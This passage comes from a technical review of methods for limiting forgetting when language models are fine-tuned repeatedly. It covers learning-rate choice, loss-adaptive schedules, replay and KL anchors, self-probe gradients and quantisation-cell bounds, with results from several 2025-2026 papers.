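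A missing warm-up is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. If the 64-update run on C-STANCE used the same settings, it had about three warm-up updates and still failed at 1e-5. The cause remains unknown, but the comparison shows that a published learning rate is of little use without the rest of the training recipe, even with the same model and data. The operator has to test a range of rates in the loop that will be run.

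### What a low rate costs

Marek and colleagues pretrained models with six million weights until they reached a set loss on English, then fine-tuned them at different learning rates until they all reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates reduced the damage to the models' English, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps stayed constant, so a rate ten times lower needed ten times as many steps and preserved no more English.

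The one-weight example behaved the same way when its rate fell from 0.01 to 0.001. Once steps are short enough, shortening them further only makes the model follow the same path more slowly. A tenfold increase in training time could easily be worse than a small amount of regression, particularly since Marek and colleagues found that replay allows high rates without much forgetting.

At very low rates, rounding can also erase most of the update when the model is saved. With AdamW, one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so 64 updates at 1e-7 move it by at most about six millionths. Many systems store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 120 millionths apart, so saving would round away most changes of this size. Cho and colleagues took the results of their five-rate sweep from 32-bit weights, which avoids the problem,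 but their 36-run sweep stored its checkpoints in bfloat16. An operator who sees no gain and no damage at a very low rate should check that the saved weights have changed.

If the number of training steps is fixed, a low learning rate may leave the model undertrained. Researchers disagree about how often this matters.

### A low fixed rate, or one that follows the loss

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the best-known case for low learning rates in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, which is separate from Lin's work on hidden regressions. They report that when a model is trained on a specialised subject, a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the damage to its general capabilities while keeping performance on that subject comparable. They add that a low rate does not always remove the damage completely, so they recommend starting with a small rate and, where that is not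 enough, adding their own method, TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting).

TALR reduces the influence of tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. If the model assigns probability p to the correct token, TALR multiplies that token's loss, −log p, by a weight of p^(1/τ). With τ = 1, a token with a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a probability of 2% gets a weight of 0.02. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that keeps every weight at or above 0.01 and resets τ at every step to the median sequence loss in the batch.

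Prashant and colleagues object that the hard tokens may be the ones the model needs to learn. A new name or unfamiliar grammatical form is hard to predict because the model doesn't know it yet. They propose keeping every token at full weight and adjusting the learning rate based on the loss instead.

Their argument starts from a limit on the damage that one step can do. In plain gradient descent, the rise in loss on old tasks is at most proportional to the learning rate times the length of the gradient, plus a smaller term. Under assumptions that keep the network's values and slopes bounded, the length of the gradient is in turn at most proportional to the square root of the current training loss, L. Together these give

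increase in old-task loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. If the learning rate stays fixed, the limit is loosest when the loss is high, typically at the start of training. Setting η = κ/√L, for some small constant κ, keeps the main term the same at every step. A batch with a loss of 4 then gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1, and a batch with a loss of 0.25 gets twice that rate. The limit on total damage still grows with the number of steps, so the schedule does not make it safe to train indefinitely.

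Prashant and colleagues call the schedule FINCH. In practice, they smooth the loss over recent batches, search for the base rate, and cap the learning rate at 5e-5. They compared FINCH with other methods by teaching two models facts about 200 fictional authors. They tested general ability with HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval (following instructions) and MMLU (broad knowledge).

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general tests |
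|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Low fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 | 63.3% | −4.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The low fixed rate prevented most of the damage, but it also reduced learning by 59% in Qwen3-4B and 45% in Llama-3-8B. Lin and colleagues gave no general rule for picking a small rate, so Prashant and colleagues used the highest one that kept average forgetting below two points on their validation tests. The small losses on the general tests are partly a result of this selection method, so the low score on new facts is more informative.

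Undertraining may explain part of that shortfall. The runs made at most five passes over the data, and Marek and colleagues' result implies that a much lower rate needs many more steps to learn as much. Prashant and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks that the models initially did badly at. A low rate may work well when a model needs to make better use of what it mostly knows, as in Lin and colleagues' guidance, and poorly when it has to memorise new facts. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

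FINCH's results are impressive, but the headline 93% reduction in forgetting is a net figure, so gains on one test cancel losses on another. Prashant and colleagues added up the average changes across two models and three tasks, and got a total loss of 61.9 points for standard fine-tuning and 3.9 for FINCH. Llama-3-8B's average change of −1.2, for example, includes a drop of 4.2 points on HellaSwag and a rise of 2.2 on WinoGrande. The paper doesn't report retention, so we don't know how many questions the models stopped answering correctly.

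They also ran some checks beyond the four general tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, Qwen3-4B lost 13.9 points with standard training and 2.6 with FINCH. FINCH helped less with keeping the model's stated confidence in line with its accuracy. The calibration error rose by 9.1 points with FINCH and 14.7 with standard training.

The theory behind the schedule is weaker than the experimental evidence, because it covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, and it gives only an upper bound on damage, which does not predict how much will occur. Still, being most cautious at the start of training fits Rofin and colleagues' observation that the features in their models also moved fastest in the first steps. Limiting the size of gradients was a poor substitute for the schedule. With a limit a hundred times stricter than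 usual, Qwen3-4B still lost 8.3 points on the general tests, perhaps because AdamW's rescaling largely undoes the limit.

A loss-adaptive learning rate might not work as intended in a self-improvement loop. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so the training loss may be low from the first batch, and the formula would then set a high rate immediately. The cap of 5e-5 would offer little protection, since it is five times the rate that severely degraded the models in Cho and colleagues' sweeps. Anyone using FINCH on self-generated text should choose the cap as carefully as the base rate.

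Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that does not reduce performance on the new task. For their low-rate comparison, Prashant and colleagues chose the highest rate that kept regression on general tests under a limit. If the first rate is below the second, the operator can choose any rate between them. In the fictional-author experiment, no fixed rate seems to have met both conditions, and testing more rates between the same two limits would not have helped.

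### From one update to many

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single updates. In their main experiments, Rofin, Prashant, Marek, Cho and their colleagues fine-tune a model once, on data it did not write, and then test it. None of them compare learning rates over repeated rounds in which a model writes its own training data, trains on it and starts the next round from the updated model.

Small differences in how many right answers each learning rate preserves could become large over repeated updates. If every update kept 97.02% of the remaining right answers, as at 1e-7 in the five-rate sweep, about 74% would be left after ten updates. If every update kept 82.22%, as at 3e-6, only about 14% would be left. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because a later update can restore a lost answer and the least secure answers tend to be lost first. The comparison is also fair only if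 ten updates at each rate would teach the model equally useful things, which nobody has tested.

In one small experiment, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on medical questions and then on C-STANCE, using a learning rate of 3e-6 and a single seed. Without replay, the model finished 5.68 points above its original medical score and 13.00 above its original C-STANCE score, so the second update did not undo the medical gain. However, its score on the held-out test with the largest drop fell by 8.79 points. Because they tried only one learning rate, the experiment can't show whether a lower one would have avoided that loss.

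*GAIN* (2026) tests several learning rates over a longer sequence, adapting GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model, to eight subject areas one after another. GAIN learns factors that rescale parts of the existing network, so its rates aren't comparable with those for ordinary fine-tuning. At a rate of 0.003, perplexity fell by 21.9% on each new subject and improved by 6.7% on earlier ones. LoRA, at 0.001, learned the new subjects about as well but made perplexity on earlier ones 17.9% worse. With GAIN at 0.01, some scaling factors had turned negative by the second subject, and they reached −1.33 by the eighth.

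The paper suggests that the learning rate, rather than the number of subjects, limits how much the updates interfere with one another. For sequences much longer than eight, it proposes lower rates or periodically moving the factors back towards their starting values. People supplied all the text in that experiment, so it tests repeated updating but not a model's ability to keep learning from its own output. The hundred-passage run by Wang and colleagues came closer to self-training because a frozen copy of the model wrote the text. That run collapsed at a learning rate of 2e-4. They did not repeat it at a lower rate, so it is unclear how much the learning rate contributed to the collapse.

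## Anchoring the model to its earlier behaviour

The hundred-passage run also had no anchor, so nothing in its training objective worked against the loss of old answers. An anchor does this by tying the model to its earlier data, outputs or weights. A low learning rate is not a substitute, because it shrinks useful and damaging updates alike.

### Data, outputs and weights

For the first two kinds, Marek and colleagues use an objective of the form

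L = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new material, L_replay is a penalty calculated on text that represents earlier behaviour, and λ is the penalty's weight. With λ = 10, a value used in several experiments, an update that raises L_replay by 0.01 is worth accepting only if it cuts L_new by more than 0.1.

In plain replay, L_replay is the model's next-token loss on the earlier text. With a KL penalty, a frozen copy of the old model is run on the same text, and L_replay measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the copy's. This uses the earlier formula with the models swapped, so it sums P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over tokens, where P is still the old model and Q the new one. The swap changes the divergence in the two-word example from 0.53 bits to 0.74.

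A weight anchor needs no text during training. The classic version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It replaces L_replay with

½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i and Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to that weight. Moving a weight by 0.01 costs 0.005 if its Fᵢ is 100 and only 0.00005 if its Fᵢ is 1, so unimportant weights stay free to learn. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, describe the method as an approximation to minimising KL divergence. The approximation is good for small changes but treats each weight separately, and it gets worse as the weights move further.

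| Anchor | Needs | Holds steady | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier data | Saved or generated text | Prediction of that text | Text from another source can pull the model somewhere new |
| Earlier outputs | Text and a frozen copy of the model | Output probabilities on that text | Preserves the old model's mistakes too |
| Earlier weights | The old weights, often with importance estimates | The weights themselves | Distance in weights is a poor guide to forgetting |

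### Why a model's own text can serve as replay

Few operators have the data on which a model was originally trained. A language model can write a substitute, because sampling from it produces text in the proportions that it learned. Training on such samples is also a way of limiting KL divergence. Written as averages over text x sampled from the old model,

KL = average of log P(x) − average of log Q(x)

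The first average depends only on the old model, which is frozen, so training cannot change it. The second average, with its minus sign, is the new model's next-token loss on text generated by the old model. Reducing that loss therefore reduces the KL divergence by the same amount.

In the two-word example (50% each before, 90% and 10% after), the new model's average loss on the old model's text is 1.74 bits. Subtracting the old model's own average loss of 1 bit leaves the 0.74 bits of divergence. A single sampled word gives a noisy estimate of the average loss, since its loss is either 0.15 or 3.32 bits. The KL penalty removes that noise by using both words' probabilities.

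The equivalence fails when the replay text comes from another source. Next-token loss then trains the model to predict the new source, while the KL penalty still penalises only changes in the model's predictions. Marek and colleagues found this when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. The model's original training data is not public, so they replayed pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3. Replaying this data with the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, but replaying it with next-token loss caused more forgetting than training with no replay.

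Self-generated text worked as well as the substitute under the KL penalty. Given only the token that marks the start of a text, the model produced documents resembling pretraining data, including the opening of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. A loop with no archive therefore needs to save only a copy of the model.

They had also pretrained a smaller model, with 205 million weights, on general web text, so they could use it to compare self-generated text directly with real pretraining data. When this model learned mathematics, KL penalties on real and generated text both kept forgetting to a minimum, and next-token replay was only slightly worse. LoRA forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning even though it learned less.

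### Replay and high learning rates

Without replay, Marek and colleagues had to choose between forgetting and long training runs. They repeated their English-to-Spanish experiment with replay text mixed into every batch and measured how long the models took to reach the target loss on Spanish. The models reached it much faster at high learning rates, and replay prevented most of the damage those rates otherwise did to their English.

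The main evidence that caution involves more than a low learning rate is that including some replay text in each batch can protect old skills without the extra steps that a lower rate needs. However, someone has to generate the replay text, and the model has to process it. By default, the replay batches in these experiments were a quarter of the size of the new-task batches.

Lower learning rates still reduced forgetting when replay was used, so the two restraints can work together. The timing experiment used models with six million weights, and most of the paper's other models had at most 46 million. Only the Verilog experiment reached a billion. Most of the experiments taught a single new task, so it remains unclear how well replay continues to work over many cycles.

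### When the model has no room left

Replay cannot help a model store more than its weights can hold. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models hold two to four bits of information per weight, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for six million weights. They pretrained one model of that size on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then taught both Spanish with a KL penalty. The first improved its Spanish without losing English. The second could improve its Spanish only by losing English, and changing λ only changed how much of each it kept.

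In a wider set of models, every model reached the target loss on Spanish under a weak penalty, though forgetting was severe. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small and heavily trained models then failed to reach the target within 100 passes over the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

When an anchored loop stops producing gains, λ may therefore be too high, or the model may have no spare capacity. Trying several values of λ helps distinguish these causes. If some middle value improves target performance with little regression, the penalty was too strong. If every gain comes with a matching loss, the model probably lacks capacity, and a larger model may help more than further tuning. This diagnosis is rough because the experiments infer capacity from model size and pretraining loss without measuring stored information directly. It could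 matter in practice, since developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

### Protection outside the replay set

Replay text can represent only some of what a model knows. Cho and colleagues tested how far replay's protection extends by organising replay into Task Banks, lists of task descriptions with a few optional examples. A frozen copy of the model writes questions and answers for these tasks, and training mixes them with the new material. Their bank contained the four replay tests described earlier, and they held out the same four tests as before.

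They first applied anchoring to the successful C-STANCE run at a learning rate of 1e-5. The table gives averages over five training runs of Qwen3-4B, and the worst change is taken from those averages.

| Training data | Gain on C-STANCE (points) | Average held-out change (points) | Worst held-out change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples only | +27.8 | −4.3 | −6.1 |
| Plus real replay, one task | +27.7 | −4.0 | −6.7 |
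| Plus real replay, four tasks | +27.9 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Plus generated replay, four tasks | +27.9 | +1.1 | +0.3 |

Rehearsing four tasks prevented the losses on the held-out tests without visibly reducing the target gain, while rehearsing one did almost nothing to prevent them. The small average improvements came in large part from SVAMP, which rose by about three points with generated replay. SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems, as does GSM8K, which was in the bank. The other three held-out tests stayed within a point of their starting scores. All four held-out tests somewhat resemble a task in the bank, so the experiment provides less evidence about skills that resemble none of those tasks, such as translation or long-form writing.

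A broader replay bank also helped when the new task was medicine. Cho and colleagues split the bank in two and compared each half with the whole. With the full bank, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights retained 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% of right answers on the held-out tests, 3 to 4.5 points more than with the better half. The medical gains were 0.3 to 0.6 points smaller than without replay.

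When the budget covered only two of the bank's four tasks, the 4-billion-weight model, given information about the medical task, picked pairs that led to 95.7% retention, compared with 92.9% for random pairs. The smaller models' choices were no better than random, so an operator with a small model should probably rehearse everything in the bank.

The medical runs in those comparisons all used 1,024 new examples. In the earlier 256-example experiment, Cho and colleagues kept the total fixed and replaced 59 of the new examples (23%) with replay. With generated replay answers, the worst held-out change improved from −1.56 to −0.68 points, but the medical gain fell from 1.17 to 0.49 points. With stored answers, the worst held-out change was −0.88 points and the medical gain was 0.98. The size of the trade-off is very uncertain, because these are averages of two runs and the 0.68-point drop in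 medical gain amounts to only three or four answers out of 512. If the computing budget allows it, adding replay to the new examples is safer than replacing some of them.

### Eight saved examples at a high learning rate

The case for fast training with replay depends on having a good supply of replay text. Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026), in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, tested what happens when there is very little. They trained models on the test questions the models had initially answered wrongly, and measured how well the models retained the ones they had answered correctly. In the harshest experiment, the methods could use only eight saved examples of correct behaviour.

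Their own method, CPLUS, uses the examples to decide which parts of an update to apply:

1. Before training, a frozen copy of the model sees two saved examples at a time and writes similar questions. It answers them itself, which gives 512 "self-probes".
2. At the start of each pass over the data, the computer calculates the gradient of the loss on the saved examples and on the self-probes, and averages the two.
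3. The optimiser proposes an update from the new material alone. For each weight, CPLUS checks whether the proposed movement would raise the averaged loss.
4. It shrinks the movements that repeatedly would, and leaves most of the others alone.

A self-probe with a wrong answer can slow a useful change, but the model never trains on that answer. In most of the paper's experiments, with a learning rate of 1e-6 for the Qwen models, CPLUS beat the main alternatives on retention in 118 of 120 settings.

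For the stress test, Cho and colleagues fixed an aggressive schedule in advance. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on CommonsenseQA with each method for ten passes at a learning rate of 1e-5, without early stopping. CPL is an earlier method that blocks harmful movements using only the saved examples.

| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers retained | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples only | 99.0% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
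| Replay of eight examples | 100.0% | 12.7% | 66.7% |
| CPL | 42.6% | 9.6% | 30.0% |
| CPLUS | 99.0% | 39.0% | 76.1% |

Replaying eight examples retained less than replaying nothing. Each method had only one training run, so this doesn't establish that sparse replay does harm, but there was no sign of the protection that Marek and colleagues saw with plentiful text. CPLUS did best but still lost 61% of the original right answers. This loss isn't visible in the overall scores. Judging from the figures, the model began with about 38% of the questions right, so even ordinary fine-tuning looked like a large improvement although the model lost most of its original right answers.

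On the same task with eight examples, but at a learning rate of 1e-6 for 25 passes, one run of CPLUS retained 71%, so the learning rate still mattered with the anchor in place. When Cho and colleagues shrank ordinary updates to the same overall size as CPLUS's, retention was 45%. When they applied CPLUS's reductions to randomly chosen weights, it was 47%. All three versions learned the new answers completely, so the protection depended on which weights moved, not just on how small the updates were.

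### Can KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that an operator can tell how much a model has forgotten, without testing every skill it has, from the KL divergence between the old and new models measured only on prompts from the new task. They fine-tuned dozens of Qwen2.5-3B models on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning could match supervised fine-tuning on the new task with much less damage to older skills, even with no KL penalty in its objective. The models it produced also had a smaller KL divergence from the original model.

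To separate the effect of divergence from that of the training method, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network that classified clothing and said whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different output patterns could be fully correct. A curve fitted to KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The best measures of weight change, including the Fisher-weighted distance behind elastic weight consolidation, explained 58%. They then calculated which fully correct set of labels was closest to the original network's outputs. The network forgot less after supervised training on those labels than after reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that forgetting depends more on the outputs a model ends up with than on the algorithm used to train it. For the language models, the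 fit to KL divergence was weaker, explaining 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the original model because it trains on the model's own attempts. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time. Keeping the correct answers in their existing proportions and dropping the rest produces the distribution closest to the original that is always correct. A human-written answer may be equally correct but so unlikely under the original model that learning it requires a much larger shift. In an experiment on the science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as it learned, behaved much like full reinforcement learning.

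In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025; not the group that tested self-evolving agents) agree about the model's own attempts but found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across their models, tasks and training methods, the correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

Some of their individual results are hard to reconcile with a general law. When a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model trained on MMLU, one kind of supervised training produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points on other tests, while another produced a larger divergence of 9.2 but a smaller drop of 11.9 points. A one-billion-weight Llama model that learned an arithmetic game through reinforcement learning had a divergence of 70.6 and no drop. Comparisons between tasks may be unfair if their answers differ in length, and the estimates used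 only 100 examples. Still, an operator should not carry a KL limit over from one task to another. A limit calibrated on repeated updates for the same task has better support, but even then the update with the larger divergence can cause the smaller drop.

Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. This barely changed the balance of gain and forgetting, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. Most of the protection against forgetting seems to have come from using new answers that the model wrote during training. Supervised training on answers the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but having it write new answers at the start of each pass reduced forgetting to little or none. Self-generated data is therefore not enough to anchor a model. When a model trains for several passes on one batch of its own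 answers, those answers become less and less typical of what it would now write.

A later paper led by Shenfeld, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), extends training on the model's own fresh attempts to tasks where the operator has worked examples instead of a scoring rule. One copy of the model, the student, writes an answer from the question alone. A second copy, the teacher, processes the same answer with a worked example in its prompt, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. When the aim was to learn facts from articles, accuracy was 89% if the teacher was given both the article and a worked answer, and 75% if it was given only the article.

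Cho and colleagues note in the Task Bank paper that this kind of training causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in published comparisons, although some can remain. One reason for the remaining forgetting may be that the teacher's distribution is the student's only target. *iSDFT* (2026) calls this a "maximum-plasticity choice", because the objective trains the student to match the teacher fully, with nothing to keep it near its earlier behaviour. The teacher is usually close to the student, since both are the same model, but a misleading example can move the teacher far from the student.

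### Frozen and moving anchors

In a repeated loop, the operator has to decide whether every cycle refers to the original model or to the model from the cycle before. Pinsker's inequality shows how different the two guarantees are. It uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. This distance is also the largest possible change in the probability of any outcome, such as the answer being correct. With KL divergence in nats,

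total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

If a cycle changes the model by at most 0.01 nats on some prompt, the probability of any outcome on that prompt can change by at most √0.005, or about seven percentage points. With a frozen anchor, the same limit applies to the total change from the original model after any number of cycles, as long as the latest model is still within 0.01 nats of the original.

With a moving anchor, each cycle can add another 0.07, so the summed bound after 20 cycles is 20 × 0.0707 = 1.41. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing from the fifteenth cycle on, when the sum passes 1. To guarantee a total change of at most 0.07 over 20 cycles, the limit per cycle would have to be 400 times smaller, at 0.000025 nats.

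The real drift may be far below the bound if successive changes partly cancel. But steady drift in one direction can do great damage without exceeding the bound. An answer's probability can fall from 50% to nearly zero in about a dozen cycles, even if each cycle leaves the model within 0.01 nats of the previous version.

Even the frozen guarantee is limited, because it applies to the divergence of the whole answer. In the earlier example, an average of 0.01 nats per token over 200 tokens adds up to 2 nats. The bound is then √1 = 1, which allows any change. An average over many prompts can also hide a large change on a few, and the guarantee doesn't cover prompts outside the anchor.

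Moving anchors can work over a short sequence. Marek and colleagues taught a model with two million weights four simple tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Replaying these examples eliminated the forgetting, whereas ordinary training wiped out the model's ability to do the earlier tasks. However, the copies could generate near-perfect examples of these tasks, and the process was repeated only three times. Over many cycles with harder material, errors in each copy's examples could be trained into the next copy.

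### What a frozen anchor prevents the model from learning

Limiting how far a model can move from its original behaviour limits improvement as well as damage. If the original model answers a prompt correctly half the time, a divergence cap of 0.01 nats lets that probability rise to about 57% at most, however many cycles follow. Answering correctly every time requires a divergence of at least log(1/p) nats, where p is the original probability of success and the divergence is weighted by the new model's probabilities. That is 0.69 nats for a model that starts at 50% and 4.6 for one that starts at 1%. Marek and colleagues' penalty uses the original model's probabilities as weights instead, so the divergence grows without limit as the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero. A penalty discourages such a correction, while a hard cap rules it out.

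The anchor should therefore leave out prompts on the target skill and prompts where the old answer is known to be wrong. A small experiment in the self-probe paper suggests that the choice of prompts matters. Cho and colleagues trained a model on medicine while using eight CommonsenseQA questions, with their true answers, to guide CPLUS. When they chose eight questions the model had originally got right, it kept 83.5% of its right answers on the rest of the test and corrected 13.4% of its wrong ones. When they chose eight it had originally got wrong, it kept 80.9% and corrected 23.5%. The experiment used only one training run for each choice of questions.

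A frozen anchor also does not protect anything the model learned after the freeze. Text from the original model contains no examples of a skill learned in cycle three, so nothing in the objective stops cycle ten from erasing it. Replacing the anchor with a newer model would protect the skill but remove the fixed limit on drift.

Adding references avoids this choice. When Cho and colleagues trained a model on four question-answering tasks in sequence, CPLUS kept a separate set of eight examples and their self-probes for every earlier task. Its final average accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 69.7% for replaying eight examples per task. A longer loop could likewise keep the original model as the reference for general abilities and add examples of each new skill once that skill has passed its tests. The reference set would grow with every accepted skill, so training against it would take more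 and more compute.

Even a well-chosen anchor cannot replace the other limits, because KL and weight penalties can fail to stop a model from collapsing on a single task when a cycle runs too long. The frozen copy is still worth keeping because the operator can compare each updated model with it before accepting the update.

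## Limiting how far the weights can move

Unlike an anchor penalty, a hard limit rules out certain weight values, however much they would help with the new task. One way to impose the limit is to train without it, then clip any weight outside it to the nearest allowed value. Another is to clip after every training step. A third is to calculate the weights with a formula that can't produce a value outside the limit.

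Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried all three in *In-Cell Learning*. They took their limits from quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that they take up less storage.

### A cell for every weight

A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and a scale shared by a block of weights (64 in most of these experiments) converts the codes into numbers. Liu and colleagues call the range of values that round to a weight's stored code the weight's cell. For example, if the available values near a weight are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, and the file stores 0.12, the cell runs from 0.11 to 0.135, the midpoints between 0.12 and its neighbors.

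Their main method, CellFill, trains only the position of each weight inside its cell and saves the result as a separate, smaller file. Rounding the updated weights with the original scales gives back the original codes, and deleting the extra file restores the original model. The purpose is partly administrative. Benchmark reports and safety reviews refer to a specific file, and ordinary fine-tuning replaces that file. Liu and colleagues don't claim that those reviews still hold for the updated model.

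CellFill calculates each weight as

new weight = stored weight + M × tanh(s × BA)

A and B are thin trainable matrices, as in LoRA, and BA is the entry of their product for that weight. M, the room the weight has to move, is the distance from the stored value to the nearer wall of the cell, minus a safety margin of 1% of the cell's width. In the example, M is 0.00975. The tanh function is nearly linear around zero, then flattens out, and always stays between −1 and 1. The slope s is usually 40.

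If BA is 0.05, ordinary LoRA moves the weight by 0.05. CellFill moves it by 0.0094, which is 96% of the maximum possible movement of 0.00975, so doubling BA to 0.1 adds almost nothing. An excessive learning rate can therefore make A and B grow very large without pushing any weight out of its cell.

The training signal also fades as a weight approaches its limit. The gradient that reaches BA is proportional to 1 − tanh², so it falls to 75% of its central value when the weight has moved half the allowed distance, 19% at nine-tenths and 2% at 99%. Each entry of A and B affects many weights, and those near their limits have little influence on how that entry is updated. The drawback is that a weight pushed to its limit by one bad step is hard to bring back. Liu and colleagues found that the tanh could saturate before the cells were full, and a later version of their recipe uses a slope of 10.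 At that slope, a BA value of 0.05 moves the weight only 46% of the allowed distance.

They also removed the bound and trained at the same rank with four different learning rates. The original file was not recoverable at any of them. At one extreme, 0.21% of the weights were outside their cells and the model had learned almost nothing. At the other, 11.26% were outside and perplexity had begun to worsen.

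### What the bounded method costs

Liu and colleagues taught Qwen3-1.7B 1,000 invented biographical facts. A tenth of the training batches came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as replay. They measured damage by perplexity on LAMBADA, a set of story passages not used in the training.

| Method | New facts recalled | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 28.7 |
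| LoRA, clipped once at the end | 24.0% ± 1.7 | 31.7 |
| CellFill, rank 16 | 44.4% ± 6.8 | 33.4 |
| CellFill, rank 64 | 66.7% ± 8.6 | 42.3 |
| All weights trained, clipped at every step | 61.4% ± 10.6 | 52.2 |

A model that had learned the possible answers but not which answers belonged to which person would score 6.5%. The ± figures are standard deviations over two or three runs.

Raising the rank from 16 to 64 increased recall by half and nearly tripled the rise in perplexity. Rank 16 learned about twice as much information per point of added perplexity, but it could not learn as much in total. An operator who tested only on WikiText would have missed the rise, because the replay text came from the same source as the test. Perplexity there improved at rank 16 and ended where it began at rank 64.

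The guarantee also depends on how the weights are saved. In the first sequence of updates on an eight-billion-weight model, rounding to a 16-bit format pushed thousands of weights out of their cells. Storing the same weights in 32 bits removed every violation. Liu and colleagues kept the 16-bit format and froze the 272,192 weights whose cells were too narrow for it, which had a negligible effect on how far the weights could move overall.

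Repeated updates reduce the room left for further movement. After each one, CellFill measures the distance from the weight's new position to the nearer wall of its cell. In four sequences on the smaller model, the average room shrank with each task after the first, to between 78% and 85% of its previous size. At 80%, only 11% would be left after ten updates. The cells act as a frozen anchor in weight space because a weight can never leave its original cell, so the loop eventually loses the ability to learn even though every check still passes.

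Rounding the updated weights to a new 4-bit file creates new cells around them, so the anchor moves instead of staying frozen. Across Liu and colleagues' recipes, this rounding changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes and lowered scores on four general tests by an average of 0.8 points.

The eight-billion-weight model learned six tasks in sequence, with replay throughout and a new file after every second task. Its final recall of each earlier task was at least 92.8% of the original level. But its recall of each new task, measured immediately after training, fell from 76% on the first task to 38% on the last in one run and from 82% to 45% in the other. Scores on the four tests of general ability also fell, by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three of them and by 13.7 points on HellaSwag, where more than half of the loss came during the first task.

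Most of the model's retention came from replay. In a matched six-task sequence on the smaller model without replay, every weight stayed in its cell, but total recall across the tasks was less than half as high as with replay.

### Is LoRA a restraint?

LoRA doesn't cap the size of an update, but it has a reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues for the view that low-rank updates move a model less.

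The main evidence here against that reputation is the experiment by Marek and colleagues in which LoRA learned less mathematics and forgot more. They trained their 205-million-weight model on 10 million tokens of mathematics, stopping when its loss on unseen mathematics began to rise. To limit forgetting, they used a learning rate of 1e-5 for every method.

Using the same learning rate for both methods probably handicapped LoRA. When O'Neill and colleagues tuned full fine-tuning to learn a first fact about as well as LoRA did, they settled on a rate of 3e-5. Their LoRA rate was 2e-4, almost seven times higher. Marek and colleagues' paper gives no LoRA rank and describes no separate search for LoRA's best learning rate. Each method also had only one run.

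A learning rate that was too low could easily explain why LoRA learned less, but it is a weaker explanation for the extra forgetting, because lower rates usually reduce forgetting. LoRA may have trained for longer before its loss stopped improving, or its low rank may have forced it to fit the mathematics through changes that interfered more with general text. A fairer test would tune each method separately and compare forgetting once both had learned the same amount of mathematics. The result shows that a method can learn less and still forget more, but it doesn't show which method forgets more when both are well tuned.

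CellFill's results don't show whether low rank helps either, because applying tanh to every entry breaks the low-rank structure. In one check on a 512 by 512 matrix, a rank-16 product became a full-rank update. When Liu and colleagues trained a full-size bounded update inside the same cells, the model learned 2.4 to 3.5 times as much as with rank 64 for the same loss of general ability. In that setting, low rank reduced learning without giving general ability any extra protection.

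### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill and colleagues tested repeated LoRA updates by teaching 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B. Most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that a certain metal melts when it gets cold. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next. They then asked the model questions it had not seen in training. Some required it to recall a fact, and others required it to apply the fact or combine it with other knowledge.

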